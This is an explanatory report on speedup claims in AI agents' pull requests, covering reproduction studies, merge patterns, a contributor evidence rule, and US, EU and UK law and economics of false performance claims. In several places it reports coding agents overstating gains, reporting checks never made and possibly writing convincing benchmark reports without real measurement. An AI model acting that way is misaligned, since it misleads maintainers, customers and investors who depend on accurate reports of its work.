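Some of the quickest merges involved hardly any review. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them, who often has the right to merge. Qi and colleagues found 306 fixes merged by the person who ran the agent, 209 of them within an hour. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays sound recordings, merged one 19-line change after four minutes. It was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks for stored data but never stores any, so the program still recomputes the data every time.

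Only 11 percent of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and some of these tests were very unlikely to fail. One, for the build tool Rsbuild, requires a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would pass even if the function became 2,000 times slower.

A maintainer who knows the program can sometimes settle a speed claim with one remark. In a graphics project for the game Skyrim, Copilot had stored the results of some repeated lookups. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". In another project, Copilot reported cutting the time to load a module from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some of the work until the first INIT command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so even if the measurement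 was right, every session would still have done the postponed work a little later.

### Running the fixes again

Qi and colleagues also ran some of the fixes themselves, in two separate experiments.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose them | At random within each language, from fixes that reported a measurement | By judgment, from fixes that changed a test and were practical to build and time |
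| Fixes they could run | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Runs of each version | 3, on one workload | 12 at each of three sizes |
| What counted as success | At least half of the claimed gain | At least 5% faster, and as fast as claimed if the request gave a number |
| Succeeded | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but not by enough | 4 | 3 |
| No clear gain, slower or broken | 13 | 9 |

Of the 13 rejected fixes that failed completely, six made the program slower. One change to a database query engine made a 1,000-row query 80 times slower. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made a benchmark 57 times slower, and the request's before-and-after comparison had measured the same branch of the code twice. In another project, the change described in the request was missing from the code, and the new build was identical to the old one. Other rejected claims were sound, including one for a fix that cut memory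 allocations per operation from 218 to 27.

The median speedup of the merged fixes was 1.8 times, but speedups often depended on input size. In java-util, a collection of Java tools, a new search method was 4.8 times faster on 600 keys but 9 percent slower on four keys, the number used in the pull request's test.

More worryingly, 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed the program's behaviour in a way the request did not mention. The researchers found this by generating tests for the changed lines and comparing the outputs of the old and new versions. The java-util search missed a key if someone had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Another fix altered the results of a permission check. A third calculated covariance in a single pass, much as GPT-5.5's variance kernel did, and its error reached 13 percent on numbers far from zero. None of the requests' own tests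 covered these inputs. Of the 28 requests whose tests would run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests could not have shown that the fix did anything.

These counts do not show how often agents' speed claims hold in general, because neither sample was random. The 23 rejected fixes all reported a measurement, which most requests do not, and an AI agent had to make up the workload for 16 of them. The merged fixes came from the minority that changed a test. The researchers also needed programs that run without a network, database or graphics processor, which favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. Even random samples of this size would give imprecise estimates. Six out of 23 is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 48 percent, and 18 out of 30 with 41 to 77 percent.

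Comparing the 6 with the 18 also doesn't show that maintainers picked the better fixes, because the two experiments define success differently. If a request claims a 4x speedup and the researchers measure 2.5x, it would count as a success in the first experiment, because the measured gain of 1.5 is half the claimed gain of 3, but as falling short in the second.

### Human contributors leave out the numbers too

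Human contributors are not much better than agents at documenting a speedup, but projects merge their work more often. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, matched by week of submission and running to June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4 percent of the agents' requests and 73.3 percent of the people's, counting open requests as not merged. Calculated the same way, the merge rate in Qi and colleagues' older collection is 50 percent.

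About four-fifths of the requests in both groups offered some support for the claim, but only about half of those gave a number for time, memory or another measure of performance. That works out to roughly 42 percent of all requests in each group. The rest of the support was mostly reasoning about the code, for example that a loop now runs once instead of twice.

The agents relied on such arguments more often than people did, and on benchmarks less often. Benchmarks were the main evidence in 46.1 percent of the agents' supported requests and 57.2 percent of people's. The agents caught up during the study, and in the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 60.1 percent for agents and 58.7 percent for people. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better. The researchers did not run the code to find out.

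Agents and people both tended to leave out the drawbacks of their changes. Storing results to avoid repeating work normally uses more memory. Of 96 requests that used this method or a similar one and reported a gain in speed or data access, only 17 also reported worse memory use, and the proportion was nearly the same for both groups.

Projects that demand evidence only from agents would therefore ignore an old weakness in how they handle performance. Human-written patches do not always produce a measurable gain either, as replays of those in SWE-Perf showed. Nobody has yet tested a matched sample of merged fixes from people and agents, so we do not know which group's claims hold more often.

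### What predicted a merge

Performance evidence did not appear to make an agent's fix more likely to be merged. In Qi and colleagues' data, projects merged 51 percent of the closed fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58 percent of those that changed no tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejected fixes were slightly more likely to report measurements, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for which agent wrote the fix.

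The history between the project and the agent was a much better guide:

| The agent's earlier requests in the project | Speed fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

How often a project had merged agents' earlier requests mattered even more. Projects that had merged at most 40 percent of them merged 33 percent of the speed fixes, while projects that had merged over 90 percent merged 84 percent. The only feature of the code that consistently made a difference was the share of deleted lines, which made up 26 percent of the changed lines in a typical merged fix and 15 percent in a typical rejected one. Preferring deletions makes sense for maintainers even when the program gets no faster, because they have less code to maintain.

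Two pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building agents, suggest how much the author's identity can matter. The agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text sent to a language model. An automated AI review appeared within two minutes, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

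Part of the gap in merge rates between people and agents comes from who is allowed to merge. In five projects that received many pull requests of all kinds from both, maintainers merged 80 percent of human requests and 41 percent of agent requests (nearly all from Devin). But many human authors merged their own work without anyone's approval. Someone other than the author merged 35 percent of all human requests and 39 percent of all agent requests.

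### Is a known author enough?

Judging a claim by its author saves a lot of time. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu says he now assumes most performance claims are false in spirit unless he has a reason to think otherwise. He makes an exception for pgrust, a Rust project that attracts many sceptical comments. He has not looked into its optimisations, but he knows its founder, Michael Malis, and trusts him not to do anything shady with benchmarks. If he had not known Malis, he would have taken pgrust for another low-quality AI rewrite. He admits that his method will sometimes be wrong, but sees no better way to cope with the volume of claims.

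As a reader deciding what to believe, Luu can reasonably trust someone he knows would be embarrassed by a false claim, because a mistake would do him little harm. A maintainer who makes the same mistake ships the code to every user. Even an honest person can make the errors that reproductions most often find, such as choosing an unlucky workload or mistaking noise for a gain.

Maintainers who trust only known authors also reject good work from strangers. Suppose a project receives 20 speed claims from known authors, 80 percent of them true, and 80 from unknown authors, 30 percent of them true. The maintainer merges 16 real speedups and 4 false ones, and rejects 24 real ones and 56 false ones. Avoiding those 56 false claims without measuring anything may be worth it for an overworked volunteer, but the project loses more real speedups than it gains.

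An agent's record deserves less trust than a person's. Many people use Copilot through the same account, and its owner can replace the underlying model at any time, so the twenty-first request may come from a different model and a more careless user than the first twenty. Maintainers may also have merged those twenty without anyone measuring speed, in which case the record shows only that they accepted the requests. Qi and colleagues treat the record as a measure of history, not of trust.

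There is a little evidence in favour of such records. FrostWire, a file-sharing program, had merged 15 of its 16 closed speed fixes from Copilot. The researchers re-ran five FrostWire fixes that claimed a specific speedup. Three achieved it, and the other two made the code faster by less than they claimed. But for two of the three that succeeded, the tests supplied with the request failed on the merged code. A project could make its records far more useful by noting each contributor's claimed speedups alongside those later measured. It could then check most requests from reliable contributors lightly, and a random few in full.

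### Policies and automatic benchmarks

Matplotlib adopted a policy to deal with a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions. It requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show that they understand the change. The policy gives maintainers someone to question, but it does not require measurements, and a contributor who understands a change can still be wrong about its speed.

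The matplotlib forum discussion *mplot3d plot_surface performance* shows that people can settle a lot about a speed claim before anyone reviews code. A contributor had built a faster way to draw 3D surfaces and asked whether the project would want it before sending a pull request. They said the prototype was not ready to merge and offered details of their measurements. Someone replied by asking which version of matplotlib they had compared it with, because version 3.11 would bring several improvements to 3D plotting. If the contributor had used an older version, part of the claimed gain would soon have been available without the patch.

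Projects can also run benchmarks automatically in continuous integration, the system that builds and tests each proposed change. The service CodSpeed posts the results for maintainers. CodSpeed's *Optimize colorize using matmul and inplace operations* reports on a change to the plotting library Datashader. Of the 52 benchmarks it covers, 7 improved and 45 did not change. The headline figure, "+44%", is the gain on the best single benchmark. Even if all seven had improved by that much, the geometric mean over the whole suite would have risen by only 5 percent. One of the seven measures graph layout, which has no obvious connection with the colouring code in the request, so its gain may be noise.

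These reports are at least as useful for catching harm as for confirming gains. CodSpeed's report *chore* (developers' usual label for routine upkeep), on an update to a library of array tools, lists 232 benchmarks, all unchanged. The service compares the proposed code with the project's main version, so a contributor cannot accidentally measure the same branch twice, as happened with the Blender add-on. The benchmarks still have to cover the operation in question, and contributors should not be able to edit them in the same request that claims the gain.

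Some performance tests count operations, such as database queries or memory allocations, instead of measuring time. Counts usually vary far less than times, so one run may be enough. But such a test can pass even when the change it supports is unnecessary. For the version-control program GitButler, Copilot added a cache and a test showing that two requests for a user's name led to only one lookup. The maintainer rejected the change because the program already had a cache for such queries.

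### A short evidence rule

A project could put the following in its guide for contributors and apply it to people and agents alike:

1. Say which operation gets faster, who uses it, and roughly what share of its running time the changed code takes up.
2. Supply one command that runs the current version and the new one on the same workload, at an everyday size and a large one, and reports time and peak memory.
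3. Supply a test that compares the two versions' answers on awkward inputs, such as empty, repeated or unsorted data.
4. If the change also makes the code simpler, the first two points are optional, provided that the request makes no claim about speed.

The first point would have exposed the INIT problem before anyone reviewed the code. The second would have revealed the two sides of the java-util search, and the third would have revealed its missing key. The exception exists because some changes are worth merging anyway. For example, Copilot submitted a small change that removed some needless memory allocations from Microsoft's ASP.NET Core. The maintainer noted that there was no benchmark but found the change straightforward to review, and the project merged it.

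The rule mainly makes a speed claim easy to check. Qi and colleagues allowed at most half an hour for each rejected fix they ran in a container, an isolated copy of the software's environment, and a maintainer does not have to watch the run. The rule would not stop a contributor from choosing a flattering workload, and an agent can write a compliant script in minutes. But a maintainer can change the input in the contributor's script and run it again, which is much quicker than writing a new script.

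However, asking contributors for evidence moves some of the maintainers' work to them. Suppose a project receives 30 requests a month that claim a speedup, and a maintainer needs two hours to measure each from scratch, or 60 hours in all. If each contributor spends an extra hour on evidence that the maintainer can read in ten minutes, the maintainer's work falls to 5 hours and the contributors' rises by 30. That extra hour may take almost no effort for someone running an agent, but a student sending in a first patch by hand may have to learn how to profile a program and write a benchmark, and could easily give up.

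Projects can lighten that burden by providing a template script and a few standard workloads. They can also run the benchmark on their own machines, so that a newcomer with an old laptop isn't disadvantaged. Where a maintainer has already taken the measurements, they can waive the first two points. The matplotlib issue included timings, so a beginner would only have had to show that the new calls gave the same results as the old ones.

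## Legal duties and checks for claims to customers and investors

Customers and investors may spend money because they believe a claimed speedup, so advertising and securities law restrict what a company can tell them. A company can be liable under these laws even for a number it measured accurately.

### The FTC's rules on meaning and evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choice. The agency does not have to show that anyone was misled.

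The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an advertisement by its overall impression, not sentence by sentence. Accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable readers may look only at the headline. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC also considers the audience, so it judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and would presumably judge one aimed at database engineers by what those engineers know.

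The FTC (1984) separately requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. It reasons that customers assume a seller has grounds for such a claim and would rely on it less if they knew it was a guess. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim without that basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. The agency had warned of this in an earlier case, which *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* describes.

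How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If a company advertises that it has a particular kind of evidence, with words such as "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence.

These rules protect businesses as well as consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 over "AI-washing" (false or exaggerated claims about AI). Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses.

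### "1.4 times faster", step by step

Suppose a start-up sells a text-search engine written by an AI agent and advertises it as "1.4 times faster than the leading library". Its engineers ran one public benchmark correctly and got that result. The benchmark uses long documents, but most customers search short log entries, on which the engine is slower and which nobody at the company tested.

1. The FTC would first ask what a reasonable customer understands by the claim. An engineer would not expect exactly 1.4 on every search, but could reasonably expect the engine to be faster in ordinary use.
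2. For most customers it is slower, so that understanding is false, although the measurement is correct.
3. A footnote that names the benchmark might not help. Few customers know what the benchmark contains, and many will not read the footnote.
4. The claim has to matter to customers. The FTC presumes that explicit claims do, and it considers information about performance likely to matter.
5. Even if the engine were faster for most customers, the company would still need to have had a reasonable basis. Testing a few customers' logs would have taken perhaps a day, so cost is a poor excuse. Experts would also expect tests that resemble the advertised use. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises companies to tailor tests to the specific claim and to obtain results that are statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Repeating the wrong benchmark a thousand times would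 satisfy only the second half of that advice.
6. If the company tests customers' logs after the FTC starts asking questions, good results do not undo the violation. They may persuade the agency to drop the matter or to ask for a narrower order.

The start-up would probably lose. It could avoid most of the problem by changing a few words:

| Wording | Evidence the company would probably need |
|---|---|
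| "1.4 times faster" | Tests on a representative range of customers' searches |
| "1.4 times faster on long documents" | Tests on a representative range of long documents |
| "Independent tests prove it is 1.4 times faster" | The same range of searches, tested by someone independent |
| "Blazingly fast" | Probably none |

### Workado and the other FTC cases

The FTC has taken action over a very similar mistake. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was over 98 percent accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, its accuracy was about 53 percent, hardly better than guessing. The agency alleged that the claim was false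 or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by a vote of 3 to 0 in August 2025. The order bars the company from advertising the effectiveness of such tools without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires Workado to keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, a term that would suit speed claims well.

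Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) summarises several other cases. The table adds the two most relevant settlements of 2026:

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv (2024) | Unsupported claims about an AI weapons scanner | Ban on unsupported claims, including about screening speed; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| DoNotPay (2025) | A "robot lawyer" never tested against human lawyers | $193,000 |
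| Air AI (March 2026) | False claims about earnings, refunds and the performance of its services | $18 million judgment, of which the operators must pay $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two partners (May 2026) | A tool said to target advertisements by listening to conversations, which the companies did not have | $930,000 |

The Cox case was about whether the product existed, and the Air AI case was largely about promised earnings. No known FTC order from 2026 addresses the running speed of AI-written software. The closest match among ordinary programs is the agency's 1996 settlement with Syncronys Softcorp, the maker of SoftRAM95, over claims that the program doubled the memory available to a Windows PC.

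The Cox case could still matter to software vendors because the FTC charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the misleading marketing material that Cox then used on its customers. A database developer that gives its resellers a misleading speed chart could face the same charge.

### Complaints by competitors

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, but a competitor can sue under another federal law, the Lanham Act, if false or misleading advertising is likely to harm its business. The competitor normally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser lacks evidence for it.

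That burden is lighter when the advertisement cites tests. Quaker State advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil reached the moving parts sooner, but not that the engines suffered less wear. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order against the advertisements. Castrol, a competitor, had to show only that the tests did not establish the advertised conclusion, without having to prove that Quaker State's oil was no better. A software company could use the same argument against a rival that cites a build-time benchmark as proof of a faster website.

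Computer companies have also taken such disputes to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own regulator. It can only recommend changes, but it is cheaper than going to court. In 2012, after a complaint from IBM, the Division recommended that Oracle drop its "20x Faster" claim because one retailer's experience did not support the broader comparison that readers would infer. Both the courts and the Division also cover private benchmarks, which the TPC's fair-use rules do not.

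### European and British rules

Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a seller can mislead consumers even with correct information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive them. A 2006 directive protects businesses and sets conditions for advertisements that identify a competitor. The features compared must be "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A benchmark that does not resemble customers' work could fail the requirement to be representative even if its result is correct.

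The EU's highest court explained what "verifiable" means in a 2006 case between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt. If an advertisement leaves out the details of a comparison, the advertiser must tell readers where they can easily find them. The 2006 directive also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This makes the company that has the data responsible for proving a speedup.

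The UK kept similar conditions for comparative advertising after leaving the EU. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for misleading claims to consumers, without going to court first. That power does not cover a database advertised only to businesses. The UK advertising code, like the FTC, requires companies to hold evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

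The choice of baseline can lead to a ruling against a performance claim. In 2003, Apple advertised its Power Mac G5 in Britain as the world's fastest personal computer, citing processor benchmarks. It had run them with the same free compiler on the Mac and the Intel machine, although Intel's own compiler gave Intel's chips higher scores. Britain's television regulator banned the advertisement after an expert advised that the Mac was at best about as fast as the best Intel-based workstations.

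### When a claim to investors becomes fraud

Founders have a strong motive to exaggerate. Nisli (2026) describes the AI label as a pricing mechanism in venture capital, where valuations rise as start-ups exaggerate what they can do. US securities law applies to listed companies and also to start-ups that sell shares to a few private funds. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove three things about a misleading statement.

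The statement must be false or a misleading half-truth. In 2024, the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not violate this part of the rule. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert has told a half-truth, while a child who does not mention the cake has only left something out. A start-up that never mentions speed does not break the rule merely because its software is slow, but if it advertises a win on one benchmark and hides eleven losses, it may have told a half-truth.

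The misleading point must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in light of everything else they know. A false speedup claim is clearly material if speed is the start-up's only advantage. The build time of vinext is unlikely to matter much to a shareholder in Cloudflare, which earns its money from other products.

Finally, the company or person must have known that the statement was misleading or been reckless about whether it was. The SEC can also use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. It applies when someone obtains money through a misleading statement in the offer or sale of securities.

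This difference matters for agent-written software because a founder who sincerely believes an agent's report of a 1.4x speedup has a reasonable defence against a charge that requires intent. But researchers have shown that agents inflate results and report checks they never made. A founder who puts an agent's number in an offering document without checking it could therefore be negligent, and perhaps reckless if an engineer had already raised doubts. No court is known to have ruled on this.

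### Invented AI and overstated performance

Most cases so far concern plainer lies. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reviews the main ones up to June. The SEC's first AI-washing settlements, in 2024, were with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is also mainly about whether the AI did the work. Saniger raised more than $40 million and allegedly told investors that the app completed purchases without human help and succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. The government says the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders. In April 2025, the SEC sued Saniger and prosecutors brought criminal charges. He pleaded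 not guilty, and both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026. A trial would be the first real test of the legal theory behind such cases, because the earlier SEC cases over AI claims ended in settlements.

The case against Kubient involved something close to a false benchmark. Kubient sold software called KAI that was meant to detect fake views of online advertisements. The company claimed in its offering documents that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors described the case as an accounting fraud, so the sentence was not for the performance claim alone.

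In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, which was no longer listed on Nasdaq, over an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance Preparing for Continued SEC AI Washing Enforcement*, the SEC compared the company's public statements with the system's performance data and found gaps. The AI existed but did less than Presto had claimed. Presto had also not disclosed that another company owned the speech recognition it used or that the system needed a lot of human help. Presto settled without a fine.

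| Case | Was AI doing the work? | How well did it perform? | Other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | Main issue | – | – |
| Nate | Main issue | Claimed success rate | – |
| Kubient | – | Invented test results | Accounting |
| Presto | Human help and another company's technology | Overstated capabilities | – |
| GenesisAI | – | – | Revenue, valuation and customers |

The case in the last row is among the newest. SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) announced a settlement in August with a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors for a marketplace of AI products. The SEC alleged that the start-up's revenue forecasts had no reasonable basis and that its customer waiting list did not exist, but it accused the founder only of negligence. The founder agreed, subject to court approval, to pay a $50,000 penalty and return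 $50,000 plus interest. A start-up that claims an inflated speedup could face a similar case even if its founder believed the number.

More cases may follow. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). He did not mention benchmarks or identify any company.

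### Has anyone been sued over a test score?

Some critics of AI companies said in 2025 that nobody had ever been sued or convicted for training a model on a test set and then publishing the model's score on that test. None of the cases above is a counterexample, and no such lawsuit has become public since.

But companies have been sued over other kinds of benchmark manipulation. Buyers of Intel's Pentium 4 accused the company of manipulating benchmarks to make the processor look faster. Intel denied wrongdoing and in 2014 agreed to pay eligible buyers $15 each. A Samsung customer alleged that the Galaxy S4 phone detected benchmark programs and ran faster while they were open, and Samsung settled in 2019. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to criminal charges over diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

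Existing law could apply to contaminated scores in the same way as to misleading speedups. "Our model solved 90 percent of the problems" may be literally true, but a reader will assume that the model had not seen the answers. If the company knew it had, the statement is arguably a half-truth. Such a case would be hard to prove because test answers can enter training data by accident, and outsiders cannot inspect the data unless a court orders the company to hand it over. The critics were apparently right that there had been no cases, but the practice could still be illegal.

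### An investor's check before funding

An investor can ask for evidence that regulators would see only after something had gone wrong. For example, a fund about to invest $5 million in the start-up with the search engine could make four requests.

The first is an independent reproduction by an engineer the fund chooses. The engineer should also find out where the speedup comes from. If most of it comes from a free component, as with vinext's newer bundler, competitors can soon get the same gain.

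The fund should also see every comparison the company has run, including failures and abandoned benchmarks. Suppose the engine is no faster than its rival, and each benchmark has a 5 percent chance of showing a false win. A company that runs 12 independent benchmarks has a 46 percent chance of getting at least one false win, which it could then present in its pitch. The fund can detect this selective reporting only if it sees the other results, so it should ask for the agent's original logs, not a summary.

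The third request is a test on a customer's workload, preferably run by the customer. The company should not control the demonstration. At Nate, Saniger allegedly restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and gave investors' orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly. The fund could ask two or three customers for a sample of recent searches and have its own engineer run them, without telling the company in advance which searches it will use.

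Finally, the fund should put the claim in the contract as a warranty, a statement of fact that makes the company liable if it is false. Many investment contracts state that the investor relied only on the promises in the contract, which can make it hard to sue over a number in a slide deck. The warranty might read: "Version 3.2 completes the attached workload at least 1.3 times as fast as the named rival on the attached machine, and the company has disclosed every comparison it ran in the past year."

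A warranty from the start-up itself protects the fund less than it appears to. If the fund owns 20 percent of the company and wins $1 million in damages from it, the fund's shares lose about $200,000 in value. If the company has failed, it may not be able to pay at all. The fund can protect itself better by paying $2.5 million at signing and the rest after the product passes an agreed test.

Checks that cost $30,000 are 0.6 percent of a $5 million investment but 30 percent of a $100,000 one. A small investor can still compare the claimed time with the hardware's limit, ask for the logs and call a customer.

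### What the law misses

Regulators see only a small fraction of doubtful claims. DLA Piper's 13 cases cover about two and a half years and every kind of AI claim. Luu comes across a bogus benchmark result at least once a week, which would be more than 120 over the same period. Many of these come from free projects with no customers or investors to mislead, so a regulator has little reason to pursue them.

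The FTC also has limited power to recover money. If a case involves only the FTC Act and does not settle, the agency has to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. Settlements are faster but leave the law unclear, because companies usually neither admit nor deny the allegations and no judge rules on them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing.

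Vague praise is generally safe. The FTC rarely pursues obvious exaggeration that customers do not take seriously, so a company can call its database "blazingly fast" without testing it. But when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the agency refused to treat the phrase as harmless because it reinforced specific false claims in the same advertisement.

Claims that use "up to" are harder to classify. A company can argue that the words promise only a maximum, and some US courts have accepted this. The FTC took a stricter view in 2012, when it settled with five sellers of replacement windows over claims about energy savings. Its orders required evidence that all or almost all customers were likely to achieve the advertised maximum. Britain's advertising regulators once let broadband providers advertise an "up to" speed that only 10 percent of customers could get. Since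 2018, the regulators have required that at least half of customers can get the advertised speed at peak times and that providers describe it as an average.

Careful lawyers could disagree about Vinext's "up to 4x faster" headline. It would be acceptable as a maximum, since one configuration reached 4.4x, but it would fail the test in the window orders because the other configuration reached only 1.6x on the same application. Cloudflare published its benchmark conditions, and no regulator is known to have objected.

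### Would new disclosure duties help?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks existing law is enough for now. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, he said that comprehensive regulation at the start of a possible technological revolution "would be foolish", and that the agency should treat illegal conduct involving AI like any other. General rules such as the ban on misleading half-truths have the advantage of applying even to new benchmarks, whereas a law that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. SEC staff took a similar position in 2024, saying that existing disclosure requirements could cover AI.

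The main argument for new duties is that existing law usually takes effect after someone has lost money, and only if the evidence comes out. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee described companies' AI disclosures as uneven. It recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. These recommendations are not binding, and a company could follow all of them and still inflate its speedups by publishing only its best benchmark. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) argues instead for aggressive enforcement by the SEC, but that would not help outsiders check claims that never lead to a case.

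A narrower duty would address that problem more directly. Companies that use a numerical speed claim to sell software or raise money would have to publish the raw results and a full disclosure report like the TPC's. This would extend the posting term in Workado's proposed order to companies that have done nothing wrong. Publishing would take little extra work, since the company should already have the evidence and an agent can prepare the files. A company with confidential test data could publish a description of it and let an independent tester see the data itself.

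Publication would let competitors and customers see which benchmark a company chose, though the company could still choose a flattering one. The EU already requires something similar for comparisons with an identifiable competitor. No study appears to have tested whether speed claims are more reliable there than elsewhere, and it would be worth finding out before other countries copy the rule.

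## What would make honest disclosure pay

The threat of legal action gives companies some reason to avoid false claims, but it does little for companies whose claims are true, because buyers still cannot tell those claims from inflated ones. Honest measurement costs money, which a company recovers only if buyers believe the result.

### What an impressive claim tells a buyer

Suppose half of all new products are faster than their rivals on a buyer's work, and their sellers all say so. The other half are no faster. When a convincing benchmark win took months of expert labour, perhaps 10 percent of sellers in the second group could produce one. Out of 100 products, the buyer would then see 50 true claims and 5 false ones, so any one claim would have a 91 percent chance of being true (50 ÷ 55). If coding agents let 90 percent of the second group produce an equally impressive claim, the buyer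 would see 50 true claims and 45 false ones, and the chance would fall to 53 percent.

In general,

chance that a claim is true = h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of products that are truly faster and f is the share of the others that claim to be. The products in the example did not get any worse. But the buyer would have guessed 50 percent before reading anything, so the claim now adds only 3 points.

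If only a fifth of products are truly faster, the same change in f lowers the chance from 71 percent to 22 percent. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu presumes that unfamiliar claims are false, which is reasonable for a reader who starts from numbers like these.

To regain the buyer's trust, a seller needs evidence that the seller of a slower product would find hard to produce. If 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones would pass an independent test, a pass raises the buyer's confidence that the claim is true from 53 percent to 83 percent.

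### How false claims drive out faster products

Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* why sellers of good products may leave a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. His main example was used cars. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, although each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

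A similar process could discourage real optimisation. Suppose a faster database is worth an extra $100,000 to a customer, and the speedup costs the developer $70,000 per sale. A buyer who is 91 percent sure of the claim would pay up to $91,000 extra, which covers the work. At 53 percent, the buyer would pay only up to $53,000 extra, and the developer would lose at least $17,000 on each sale. If half of the honest developers quit, buyers would see 25 true claims for every 45 false ones. Their confidence in each claim would fall to 36 percent, and more developers would have a reason to leave. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

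Unlike a used-car seller in Akerlof's model, a founder who trusts an agent's report may know no more about the product's speed than the buyer does. In that model, trade continues when both sides are equally uncertain, but buyers pay for average quality, so a developer still earns nothing extra for being better than average.

### Silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it.

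Suppose five databases have true speedups of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. If no seller publishes a number, buyers assume the average, 1.6, so the sellers of the two fastest products gain by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the other three average 1.4, so the seller with 1.6 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.3, which gives the seller with 1.4 a reason to publish. Buyers can then infer that the last product has a speedup of 1.2, even if its seller publishes nothing.

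The argument needs several conditions:

- Each seller knows how good its product is, and buyers know that it knows.
- Sellers cannot lie, because buyers can check what they publish.
- Publishing costs very little.
- Everyone ranks the products in the same order.
- Buyers treat silence as bad news.

A seller who runs twelve benchmarks and publishes only the best result can meet the second and third conditions, since the number is accurate and easy to publish. The fourth fails because a product can rank first on one workload and last on another. The fifth fails because buyers who see only one result do not know to ask about the other eleven.

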